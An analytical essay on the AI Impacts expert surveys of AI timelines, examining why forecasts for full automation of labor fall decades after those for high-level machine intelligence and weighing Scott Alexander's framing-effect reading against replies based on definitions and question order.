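# Are AI researchers' timeline forecasts incoherent? Scott Alexander's reading of the HLMI–FAOL gap, and the replies

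## The two survey questions and the gap between their answers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a questionnaire from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. AI researchers answered it in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its best-known part asks in two ways when machines will outperform people at all paid work. Some respondents give dates for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others give dates for "full automation of labor" (FAOL), when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two events look nearly the same, but in all three surveys the forecast date for FAOL was more than sixty years after the date for HLMI. In 2017 the blogger Scott Alexander read this gap as a sign that the experts have no settled view. Others reply that the two questions differ in substance.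 The dispute affects what such surveys can be used for.

### Who answered

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first survey together with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They wrote to researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading conferences on machine learning. Of the 1,634 authors they contacted, 352 replied, or 21%, as Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

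Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that they contacted about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences and got 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. The third round, in October 2023, drew on six publication venues instead of two and offered $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

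Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, that the respondents know AI research but are not professional forecasters. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI or something like it would arrive.

To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions. Different people therefore answered the HLMI and FAOL questions, and more people were asked about HLMI. In 2023, there were 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

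### The definitions and their logical order

The survey defines HLMI as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to disregard any part of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They were also asked to "think feasibility, not adoption", meaning whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone uses them for it.

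The FAOL question first defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, with the same two instructions attached. Full automation of labor is reached "when all occupations are fully automatable". The version of the questionnaire that AI Impacts (2022) used explains that this means people could build machines, for any occupation, "to carry out the task better and more cheaply than human workers", where "the task" means the occupation.

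If an occupation is a kind of task, the rest is short. Machines that beat people at every task beat them at every occupation too, so HLMI implies FAOL. Every possible future in which HLMI has arrived by some year t is then also a future in which FAOL has arrived by t, and the probabilities must follow:

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t), for every year t.

Someone who gives HLMI even odds by 2060 should give FAOL at least even odds by 2060, so their 50% date for FAOL should be no later than their date for HLMI. The FAOL date could be earlier, because many tasks are not anyone's occupation and machines might master those last.

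Grace (2017) wrote in *Some survey results!*, a blog post on the first survey, that FAOL "is logically required to be before HLMI". Grace and colleagues are more cautious in the journal article. They allow that an occupation might be a complex task, a set of tasks, or only something closely connected with tasks, and conclude that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is near. Even if only the weaker claim is true, it is not obvious how FAOL could come decades after HLMI.

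If every respondent would give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI for each year, the mean probabilities would follow the same order. But the two means come from different people, and chance differences between the groups can reverse that order. This may have happened in the 2022 survey, where one group's median was 5% for AI advances causing human extinction or a similar loss of power, and another group's median was 10% for the narrower case in which this happens because people cannot control AI. AI Impacts noted that noise could explain that result, because different random subsets had answered.

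Noise is a poor explanation for the HLMI–FAOL gap, which runs to decades and has pointed the same way three times. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that pessimists about AI progress happened to collect in the FAOL group each time. The cause has to lie in the questions, or in how people understand and answer them. (They do differ in a few other respects, such as the run of questions about particular jobs that comes before FAOL.)

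### The dates

The table gives the aggregate forecasts, each of which combines all the answers to a question into one probability curve. The number of answers is in brackets. For 2016, it includes answers that later cleaning would have removed.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 (259) | 2036 | 2138 (97) | 77 years |
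| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 (461) | 2050 | 2164 (202) | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 (1,714) | 2037 | 2116 (774) | 69 years |

Sources differ slightly on the 2016 figures because the forecasts were for 45 years ahead for HLMI and 122 for FAOL. Counting from 2016 gives 2061 and 2138, and counting from 2017 gives 2062 and 2139. The paper's abstract rounds 122 to 120, which gives 2136 for FAOL when counting from 2016. For 2022, some pages give the HLMI date as 2059. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that it changed to 2060 because of small revisions to the code and data cleaning. The version that the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published in October 2025 keeps the preprint's dates for both events.

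There has been a further survey since. In July 2025 Grace wrote in the comments on AlexChalk's Effective Altruism Forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that the 2024 results "should be out soon". The journal article came out three months later and has nothing more recent than 2023.

The FAOL date has moved far more than the HLMI date. Between 2016 and 2022, HLMI barely changed while FAOL moved 26 years later. A year after that, FAOL moved 48 years earlier. The smaller samples must explain part of this. Among people who answered in the form "in how many years", Grace and colleagues estimated that the HLMI forecast fell by about 12 years from 2022 to 2023 (confidence interval 8 to 17) and the FAOL forecast by about 38 (13 to 62). So there is good evidence that the gap exists, but its exact size in any one year is uncertain.

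The gap also appears within groups that otherwise disagree. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 results, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and FAOL in 104, while those who took theirs in North America expected them in 74 and 169. More oddly, both of these small groups expected the automation of a single occupation, AI researcher, decades after HLMI, which covers every task. The Asian group put it 109 years away and the North American group 124. In 2023, the aggregate dates for surgeons and AI researchers also fell after the date for HLMI.

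The gap is much smaller for questions about narrow tasks. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, the one forecast to come last was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, at 27 years, compared with 24 for HLMI. Strictly speaking, this is also the wrong order, but only by three years.

AI Impacts also estimated a date by a third method, and the result was close to the HLMI forecast. Respondents said how long they had worked in their own area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending those rates in a straight line gave a median of 19 years in 2023, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The method is crude because the areas together do not cover all human tasks and most respondents thought progress was speeding up. Still, it would be strange for most researchers to see their own field reach human level some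 seventy years before machines could do every job.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent in these surveys gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents get fixed-probabilities questions, in which they estimate how many years it will be until there is a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of the event. The other half get fixed-years questions, in which they estimate the probability of the event, usually within 10, 20 and 50 years. Respondents get the same type of question throughout. For HLMI, the longest fixed period is 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an early survey, which AI Impacts kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.

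People give different answers to the two forms, although both forms pick points off what should be the same curve. In 2023 the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years away in the fixed-years group. In 2016 the median answer was 40 years among people who had to name the year with a 50% chance, but 30% among people who had to give the chance within 40 years. This is a framing effect in the strict sense, because only the way of asking changes. No one knows which form gives the better forecasts, and AI Impacts combines the two.

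The combining goes as follows. For each respondent the analysts fit a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, whose cumulative form starts at zero today and rises towards one. They choose the parameters that minimise

Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))²,

where tᵢ and pᵢ are the respondent's three times and probabilities and F is the fitted curve. Then they take the plain average of all n curves, year by year:

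A(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

A is the aggregate forecast, and the 50% date is the year in which it reaches one half.

A two-parameter curve usually cannot pass through three points, so the first step, fitting the curves, loses some of what people said. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reworked the 2023 data with curves that fit exactly and found that this changed the overall results very little. The averaging matters more. If one respondent is almost sure that FAOL will happen by 2100 and another is almost sure it won't, their average for 2100 is about 50%, which neither believes. Adamczewski found a pattern close to this in the 2023 FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100, which clustered near zero and near one. The HLMI answers showed no such split. The 50% date of 2116 for FAOL therefore reflects a balance between two camps more than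 the opinion of a typical researcher.

Averaging also gives a long tail to the forecast for any question that many people answer with "centuries" or "never". When Adamczewski reran the original method, HLMI reached a 20% chance in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. FAOL reached 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (close to the published 2116) and 80% in 2843. The gap between the two forecasts grows from 20 years at the 20% mark to more than 700 years at the 80% mark.

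### The gap in plain medians

Fitting and averaging can stretch the numbers, so the next table shows the median raw answers, from Grace's blog post for 2016 and from Adamczewski for 2023. A dash marks a horizon that the question did not include.

| Median answer | HLMI 2016 | FAOL 2016 | HLMI 2023 | FAOL 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% | 30% | 2% |
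| Chance within 40 years | 30% | – | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 3% | – | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 |

In every row that allows a comparison, HLMI gets a higher probability than FAOL, which is the wrong order. In 2016 the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was a thousand times the median chance of FAOL. By 2023 the ratio had dropped to fifteen, mostly because the FAOL figure was no longer so close to zero. In the two rows with different horizons, the FAOL group considered a period ten years longer than the HLMI group did, but still gave a tenth of the probability in 2016 and a fifth in 2023.

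The two 50% medians were 50 years apart in both surveys, noticeably less than the 77 and 69 years between the aggregate forecasts. (The 2016 paper gives 100 years for FAOL where the blog post gives 90, which would make the 2016 gap 60 years.) Some of the headline gap therefore comes from the averaging, but most of it is present in the respondents' own answers.

A few extreme answers don't explain the gap. The 2023 respondents disagreed widely about the chance of reaching each milestone within 20 years. The middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75% for HLMI and from 0% to 30% for FAOL. The median HLMI answer, 30%, was as high as the 85th percentile answer in the group asked about FAOL.

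## Scott Alexander's argument that the experts have no settled view

Alexander made the argument in *SSC Journal Club*, posted on his blog Slate Star Codex on 8 June 2017, the same day as Grace's blog post about the survey. He began with the headline result, even odds of HLMI by 2062, and called it "a bit misleading" on its own because the same survey gave 2139 for FAOL. He took the two questions to be "basically the same" and thought the researchers had included both just to test for a framing effect. He concluded that if rewording a question can move the answer by 77 years, it is "hard to argue AI experts actually have a strong opinion on this".

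Grace and colleagues had been a little more guarded in the paper. They described FAOL as "logically similar" to HLMI, with more emphasis on employment, though in the supplement they do list it as one of three ways of eliciting HLMI forecasts. (Alexander also got a number wrong. Respondents gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, not 20%.)

The experts also disagreed a lot with one another, which the averages don't show. Some were practically certain of HLMI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. Alexander wrote in summary that "everything they say contradicts each other and quite often themselves".

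Alexander still found the survey useful because it showed that AI researchers are "really unsure". People kept insisting that no serious researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050, but he estimated that a few dozen of the experts were certain it would come before then. He concluded that people should be less confident about the whole subject.

Alexander's claim that the experts have no settled view is fair for the field as a whole, but not for every researcher in it. A researcher who gives HLMI a 100% chance by 2035 is certain. Many respondents also seem unaware of how much they disagree. Grace reported that more than half of those asked in 2016 thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 44% thought so.

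At the end of the post, Alexander disclosed that he was dating Grace, the survey's lead author. Readers may want to discount his warm praise for the survey, but the relationship hardly explains an argument that makes the survey's best-known number look less meaningful.

### The puzzle about AI research

Of the four occupations in the survey, respondents expected AI research to be automated last, in about 80 years by Alexander's reading. Alexander made fun of this, but his serious explanation was that people know how complicated their own work is because they do it every day, while they picture other people's work only in outline. Writing a bestseller, which respondents expected AI to do in 33 years, looks easier to someone who doesn't write novels.

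Alexander was more puzzled that respondents expected full automation to take about another forty years. He wondered whether they had some unlisted job in mind, or whether framing and misunderstanding were to blame again. The long delay also fits badly with the idea that automating AI research would greatly speed up further progress, since the remaining jobs should then be automated soon after.

The forty years are less odd than they seem, because FAOL arrives only with the last job. Anyone unsure which job that will be should put FAOL later than any particular one. Respondents had also just named a job they expected to be among the last, so they had another job in mind. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the largest category of these write-in answers was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). This fits Alexander's guess about familiar work rather well.

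The figure of 80 years may also be too low. In the 2016 table by region, it is the forecast of respondents who took their first degree in Europe. Those who took theirs in Asia or North America gave much later dates.

### Opinions formed on the spot

Alexander did not explain in 2017 why wording should matter so much, but he did six years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. He starts from the observation that most people have no worked-out answer to most questions. In a 2010 poll, more respondents supported the right of gays to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals" to do so. Alexander doubts that anyone was confused about whether these were the same people. In his account, respondents without a firm view made one up when asked, and a word with friendlier or colder connotations influenced their answer, while committed supporters and opponents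 would have given the same answer to either version.

The political scientist John Zaller developed a well-known theory of this kind in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In Zaller's account, people mostly don't have finished opinions. They have considerations that point in different directions, and they answer from whichever ones are on their mind. Wording and earlier questions affect which ones those are, and therefore the answer. This is a milder diagnosis than having no opinion, because the considerations are real even though the person has never combined them into an overall view.

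Alexander thinks AI researchers were in a worse position than the people in the poll. Most people have at least come across the principles behind gay rights, while many of the surveyed experts had worked on computer vision or robot arms and might never have thought about human-level AI "in these exact terms".

In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much thought they had given to when HLMI or something similar would arrive. A third answered "very little" or "a little", 28% "a moderate amount", and 39% "a lot" or "a great deal". Alexander's description therefore seems right for a large minority. The rest may still have had no date in mind, since people can think about a question for years without reaching an answer. But if Alexander is right, the HLMI–FAOL gap should be smallest among the people who have thought most about when HLMI will arrive, and a researcher could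 check this.

The poll is also an imperfect comparison because it offered only a few answers. Its wording could only push people from one answer to another, whereas a forecast can be any number of years. Someone who feels that human-level AI is "a long way off" could say 40 years or 90 without changing their mind. Alexander concedes that going from 45 years to 122 is "more than a push", and tries to explain how people might arrive at such numbers.

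### Platt's Law

Charles Platt observed that forecasts of transformative AI tend to put it about thirty years away, whenever people make them. Alexander calls this Platt's Law and says thirty years is appealing because it is close enough for listeners to care but far enough away that nobody will ask which current line of research will produce the breakthrough. The forecaster will also probably have retired by then.

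Alexander admits that the survey's averages of 45 and 122 years don't fit the law, but he suggests that respondents reason in a similar way. They look for a number of years that sounds reasonable and shows faith in science without seeming naively optimistic. The same number would still sound reasonable a few years later, so the forecast date would keep moving later.

Alexander tested this on the 32 narrow milestones in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, such as folding laundry or composing a hit song. If respondents had a date in mind, it should have stayed the same unless they learned something new, but if they had a number of years in mind, the date should have moved six years later. The dates moved a median of three years later, which Alexander describes as about halfway between the two.

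But few of the milestones were near halfway. In Alexander's table, ten dates moved one or two years later and twelve moved five or more years later. The main reason seems to be that the median answers were often round numbers. In 2022, the median for 22 of the 32 milestones was exactly five or ten years away. If a milestone's median stayed at ten years away, its date moved six calendar years later, but if the median fell from ten years to five, the date moved one year later. Round numbers suggest rough guesses, which fits Alexander's account, but a careful forecaster who was unsure would also round.

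Platt's Law fits the forecasts for the two big questions poorly. If forecasters had kept a constant distance between 2016 and 2022, both dates would have moved six years later, but HLMI barely moved and FAOL moved 26 years. The law also can't explain the HLMI–FAOL gap by itself. If people name a distance that sounds reasonable for human-level AI, both groups should name about the same one. Alexander also has to assume that a longer wait sounds reasonable for "every occupation" than for "every task", and this assumption accounts for the gap.

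### The argument in premises

Alexander does not set the argument out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. HLMI and FAOL are the same event, or so close that a date for one more or less fixes the date for the other.
2. The people who answered about HLMI and the people who answered about FAOL had similar beliefs to begin with.
3. The two groups gave very different dates.
4. People with settled views about when something will happen would not give dates decades apart because of wording.
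5. So the experts, by and large, have no settled view about when it will happen.

Critics mostly dispute that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, because two different events can have different dates. In *SSC Journal Club*, Alexander had considered a similar explanation for another discrepancy. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, about twenty years before Grace's HLMI date. Alexander noted that the earlier survey's definition was easier to satisfy, since machines only had to do most professions as well as a typical person. But he thought it more likely that the dates differed because the earlier survey had included people from more eccentric branches of the field.

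The groups look comparable. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and the largest known difference between respondents, which is by region, is too small to explain the gap. Even if every HLMI answer in 2016 had come from North America (74 years) and every FAOL answer from Asia (104 years), the gap would still have been thirty years. The difference in dates is also secure, since even the plain medians are about fifty years apart.

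The remaining claim is that a change of wording would not shift settled views. This is plausible for someone with a worked-out model of AI progress, but less so for someone who is firmly convinced that human-level AI will come in this century or the next and has no opinion on anything more exact. That person has a settled view but still has to pick a 50% date almost arbitrarily. Alexander's evidence is therefore stronger support for experts having no settled date than for their having no settled view at all.

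Sensitivity to the form of a question may also be normal, even on topics people know well. Alexander's example is image classification, which is close to many respondents' own work. Respondents asked for the year by which success had a 50% chance answered 2020, but those asked for the chance of success by 2026 also answered 50%. Grace and colleagues point out that forecasting researchers had already documented differences between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions in other settings. So a framing effect doesn't prove that people have never thought about the subject.

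The effect of the question's form, however, gives Alexander some support even if HLMI and FAOL are different events. Both forms ask about HLMI, yet in 2023 their 50% dates were still 17 years apart. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post by a former employee of AI Impacts, cites this gap and concludes that researchers don't seem to answer from "a self-consistent model of the future". Adamczewski remarks that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say the experts disagree.

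### From group averages to individual beliefs

Alexander's remark that the experts "quite often" contradict themselves goes further than the evidence. The two dates come from different groups of people. They show that the average answer depends on the question, but the groups' answers can differ even if no one in either group holds inconsistent beliefs. Alexander did not have the individual answers when he wrote the post, as he acknowledges there in another context.

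Random assignment does allow one conclusion about individuals. In Adamczewski's breakdown of the 2023 fixed-probabilities answers, at least 85% of the HLMI group expected a 50% chance within 50 years. At least half of the FAOL group expected it to take 70 years or more. Both groups are random samples of the same respondents, so these shares should be roughly right for all of them. Let H be the number of years a person would give if the survey asked about HLMI, and F the number the same person would give if it asked about FAOL instead. Then

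P(H ≤ 50 and F ≥ 70) ≥ 0.85 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.35.

So at least 35% of respondents, give or take sampling error, would have put FAOL twenty or more years later than HLMI, which is too many for the gap to be due to a handful of suggestible people. The real share could be far higher.

Even so, these people need not hold contradictory beliefs. Someone who would say 40 years to one question and 90 to the other may never have compared them, and on seeing both might correct one answer or explain why they should differ. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* makes a similar point about the mathematics problems that respondents expected machines to solve only after HLMI. Most people who gave a date for HLMI had not first considered those problems, so the odd order is not evidence that most individuals were inconsistent.

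There are a few direct signs of inconsistency. In 2023, 196 of the 2,778 participants (7%) gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, even though an event can't become less likely to have happened by a later date. Grace and colleagues treated these answers as errors and removed them. Some were probably misunderstandings. Seven of these people gave probabilities that added up to 100%, perhaps because they were dividing the chance between separate periods.

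In the 2016 FAOL group, whose members also gave dates for the four listed jobs, the Asian respondents put full automation five years before the automation of AI research. This is impossible, because full automation includes AI research. If every person's curve for AI research had been at least as high as their curve for FAOL, the averages would have been in that order too, so at least one person's curves must have been in the wrong order. The result may not show much more than that, because the group probably had only about thirty people and the curves only approximate their answers.

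A better check would compare each person's FAOL date with the date the same person gave for a job they expected to be among the last automated. An earlier FAOL date would contradict the other answer, while a much later one would be consistent with it but would need explanation. AI Impacts has put the anonymised 2023 answers online, but no one seems to have published this comparison.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) also tested whether people give the same answer twice. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, they asked the 2016 respondents the HLMI question again in 2019. They could match the answers of 49 people, each of whom got the question in the same form both times. The group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. When they tested the two forms separately, they found a significant change for the fixed-years questions (p = 0.03) but not for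 the fixed-probabilities questions (p = 0.86).

The group's date shifted by 14 years between the two surveys, which is small next to the HLMI–FAOL gap, but this is only weak evidence that its members have settled views. The group's date can stay much the same while individual answers move in opposite directions, and a person can repeat an answer from memory or choose the same round number again. The repeat survey did not include the FAOL question, so it can't show how much a change of wording would have changed the same people's answers.

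The obvious experiment is to ask some people about both HLMI and FAOL, as the former AI Impacts employee suggests. Similar dates from people who had seen both definitions would favour Alexander's explanation, but if they still put FAOL decades later, they would presumably have a reason.

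## The reply that the two questions ask different things

People who put full automation decades after HLMI might have taken "every task" and "every occupation" to mean different things. They could then have settled views about both and a good reason for the gap. In that case, Alexander's premise that HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event would be wrong.

The people who ran the survey have not settled the matter. "We do not know what accounts for this gap", Grace and colleagues write in the journal article. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues had listed four possible causes:

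- Respondents may have expected a disruption to science, which only the HLMI question told them to disregard.
- Thinking about particular jobs first may have changed their expectations.
- They may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as part of a task.
- They may have thought FAOL required employers to adopt the machines.

The journal version leaves out physical work and adoption, although both ideas came from experience testing the questions. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods (October 2025), people in those tests took the survey while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant.

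On 7 February 2025, Jeffrey Heninger, a former AI Impacts employee, published a LessWrong post about the gap. Heninger considers much the same explanations, finds none of them completely satisfactory, and thinks several could each contribute. Heninger's best guess is that the cause has something to do with what people imagine a "task" to be.

The explanations lead to different predictions about particular jobs, so the FAOL group's other answers help distinguish between the explanations. Before the FAOL question, this group gave dates for four named jobs and for one they chose as likely to be among the last to become automatable. The table shows the plain medians that AI Impacts published for 2016, with HLMI for comparison.

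| Median answer, 2016 | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% | 50% |
| HLMI | 40 | 10% | – |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% | 10% |
| Respondent's own "last" job | 100 | 0% | 3.5% |
| FAOL | 90 | 0.01% | 3% |

### What counts as a task

According to Heninger, Grace meant "task" so generally that a whole occupation would count as one complicated task. The FAOL question calls an occupation "the task", but the HLMI group never saw that sentence. In ordinary speech, a task is usually something narrow and well specified. A machine could perhaps do every such task and still fail at the broad, vague responsibilities that many jobs include.

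A surgeon's job might break down into reading scans, deciding whether to operate, explaining the risks, cutting and stitching, dealing with unexpected bleeding, and checking on the patient's recovery. Even if machines did each of these tasks better and more cheaply than any surgeon, someone would still have to notice when one patient's confusion matters more than the next operation, and switch tasks. Patients may also want to talk to a human, and the law may require a licensed person who can be held liable.

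Respondents were supposed to ignore the advantages of being human and to ignore adoption, which rules out the patients' wishes and the law and leaves only the coordination. If "look after this patient from referral to discharge" counts as a task, then under HLMI machines already do it better, and no part of the job remains. But if only the short items count as tasks, coordination remains as a real part of the job, and HLMI could come before anyone can automate surgery.

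Labour economists have also got different results for whole jobs and for the tasks within them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how Frey and Osborne had experts judge whether whole occupations could be automated, then trained a classifier on those judgements. They put 47% of US jobs at high risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the tasks within each job and put the figure at 9–14% across OECD countries, according to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026). Here automation looked easier when the question was about whole occupations, the opposite of what happened in the AI survey. The comparison is limited because the economists estimated the share of jobs at risk, while the AI survey collected dates. But the economists argue that most jobs contain something machines find hard, which is a reason to expect a job to be automated later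 than most of its tasks, but not later than all of them.

The narrow reading of "task" does fit the answers about AI research. In the 2023 results that Grace and colleagues report, respondents gave machines even odds of replicating a high-quality machine-learning paper within 12 years and of researching and writing one within 19. Yet they expected the job of AI researcher to be automated later than HLMI, which they put 24 years away. Grace had warned in 2017 that an occupation like "math researcher" should come later than the narrow task of "math research".

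Respondents came close to estimating how long the step from tasks to jobs would take. The survey asked them to assume that HLMI exists and to say how likely it was that machines would be vastly better than people at "all professions" within thirty years. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2023. If machines were vastly better at every profession, FAOL would have arrived, or nearly so (the survey also counted machines that were only vastly cheaper). The typical respondent therefore seems to have expected FAOL no more than about thirty years after HLMI, well short of the fifty years between the plain medians. FAOL should come even sooner than that, because it only requires machines to be better and cheaper, not vastly so.

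### Physical work and adoption

If respondents took "task" to mean only mental work, HLMI requires software that thinks as well as any worker, while FAOL also requires robots. Heninger notes that this reading implies AI researchers expect robotics to take more than fifty years to match the human hand, even with AI's help. That conflicts with their other answers. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years. AI research is nearly all mental work, so even a purely mental HLMI should include it, but respondents expected it to become automatable later than HLMI. The jobs they named as likely to be among the last automated were not mainly manual either. After computing and science, the largest categories in 2023 were healthcare practitioners (56 answers), management (49) and the arts, media and sports (39).

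The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey that deliberately left out physical work. It asked a panel of AI experts about systems that outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the median date, assuming that happens, was 2050. So a question about occupations can produce a date close to the one for HLMI. But this panel included economists and policy researchers, it answered in 2026, and its definition left out the hardest tenth of the tasks, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to leaving out physical work.

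The survey's wording and question order count against the adoption reading, although "full automation of labor" does sound like something that has happened to the economy, not just something that could. In the 2022 questionnaire that AI Impacts used, the instruction to think of feasibility comes once before the HLMI question and twice in the block of questions leading up to FAOL, so the FAOL group got more warnings against this reading. Respondents also first saw the phrase "full automation of labor" after they had given a date for the job they had picked as "last", and in 2016 the median for that job was already 100 years, so the phrase can't have caused that delay. Some people may have been thinking of adoption all along, but then it is odd that they expected truck drivers and salespeople to be replaced so soon.

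According to Heninger, such respondents would be imagining more than fifty years in which machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people, but employers still hired people. A commenter on the post argues that competition would prevent this, because a firm that automated everything except its chief executive would be slowed by that person and lose out to a rival that automated the chief executive too.

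The same commenter suspects that some respondents give very late FAOL dates because they resist the idea of AI taking control. Automating all work includes automating managerial, political and strategic decisions, which clashes with the common view of AI as a controllable tool. This might explain why so many people gave FAOL almost no chance even by 2100. But "every task" includes those decisions too, so the same resistance should also lead to later HLMI dates. The explanation therefore depends on respondents reading "task" narrowly, so that they don't think of running a company or a country.

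### The clause about disruption

Respondents asked about HLMI were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group had no such instruction. Someone who expected a war or a collapse could therefore give FAOL a much later date without misreading anything or contradicting themselves.

It is possible to work out how likely the disruption would have to be. Let d be the chance of a major disruption to science before year t. If HLMI implies FAOL, then every future in which there is no disruption and HLMI has arrived by t is also a future in which FAOL has arrived by t. So

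P(FAOL by t) ≥ (1 − d) × P(HLMI by t, given no disruption),

and therefore

d ≥ 1 − P(FAOL by t) / P(HLMI by t, given no disruption).

The 2023 medians for twenty years ahead were 2% for FAOL and 30% for HLMI, so d would have to be at least 93%. With the 2016 medians of 0.01% and 10%, it would have to be at least 99.9%.

Very few people can have believed that. The questions about particular jobs also lacked the clause, yet in 2016 respondents gave truck driving a 75% chance of becoming automatable within the same twenty years. Heninger considers whether respondents expected AI to cause the disruption, or campaigners to stop AI development, but doubts that most read the wording closely enough for the clause to matter. The clause probably explains almost none of the gap.

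### The questions that came before FAOL

Thinking through the parts of a job, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to change how long people expect it to take. In a 2004 study, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people how many days they would need for their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy gifts for gave longer estimates. Kruger and Evans argued that people overlook many parts of a job unless prompted to think of them.

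Later work found that the effect depends on which parts people think about. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, asked 152 students how long it would take them to format a dictionary entry. One group read that the work included adding italics and bold type, which is quick. Another read that it included adding special phonetic characters, which is slow. A third read no details. The students reminded of the quick parts gave significantly shorter estimates than either of the other groups. Those reminded of the slow parts gave the longest estimates, but these were not significantly longer than those of the group without details. In another experiment, mentioning parts that people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

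The FAOL group had to think of a job that would be among the last to go, which is about as slow a part as anyone could pick. The HLMI group had no examples. (Heninger writes that they had seen four narrow tasks first and may have taken these as typical. But in the 2022 questionnaire from AI Impacts, HLMI comes in the first of seven parts and the narrow tasks in the fifth, and Grace wrote of the 2016 survey that the HLMI question "was asked on its own".)

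Unpacking predicts that the FAOL answers will be close to the answers for the "last" job. In 2016 they were, with medians of 90 and 100 years and chances within fifty years of 3% and 3.5%. This isn't strong evidence by itself, because full automation can't come before the last job is automated, so a careful person would also give similar dates. But HLMI covers that last job too, so the HLMI group would also have needed a date of around 100 years if they had thought of the same job and judged it the same way. Unpacking offers a simple reason why they didn't give one, since nothing reminded them of that job.

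It is less clear that the effect is large enough. The experiments were about chores that take minutes or days, and no one has shown that a reminder can add fifty years to a forecast about technology. Unpacking also doesn't easily explain why the median forecast for automating the job of AI researcher was ten years later than the one for HLMI, since respondents had not yet been asked to name a "last" job. The narrow reading of "task" explains that difference better.

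If unpacking is the cause, the gap is still a framing effect. The HLMI question covers every hard job even if none is mentioned, so a reminder of one changes what people think about without changing the question. Unpacking also fits Zaller's theory of how people form their answers, but it reflects somewhat better on the experts than Alexander's account does. The FAOL group may have given late dates because they had just thought about a difficult case, and in Kruger and Evans's experiments, people who listed the parts of a job were less likely to underestimate the time it needed.

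### How much of the gap this explains

Real differences in meaning probably explain some of the gap, but less than half of it. The best candidate is the narrow reading of "task", and the answers about "all professions" suggest that it accounts for thirty years at most. The ten years between the 2016 medians for HLMI and for the job of AI researcher may be a better guide to its size. Differences over physical work and adoption might add a little, since some people who tested the questions seem to have read such differences into them. Most of the fifty years between the plain medians appears only when respondents consider the last job to be automated, which the HLMI question also covers.

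These figures are rough, because they compare medians from different questions and some respondents must have seen a much bigger difference between tasks and jobs than the typical respondent did. Still, Alexander's premise looks too strong as stated, but his view that most of the gap comes from framing holds up fairly well.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

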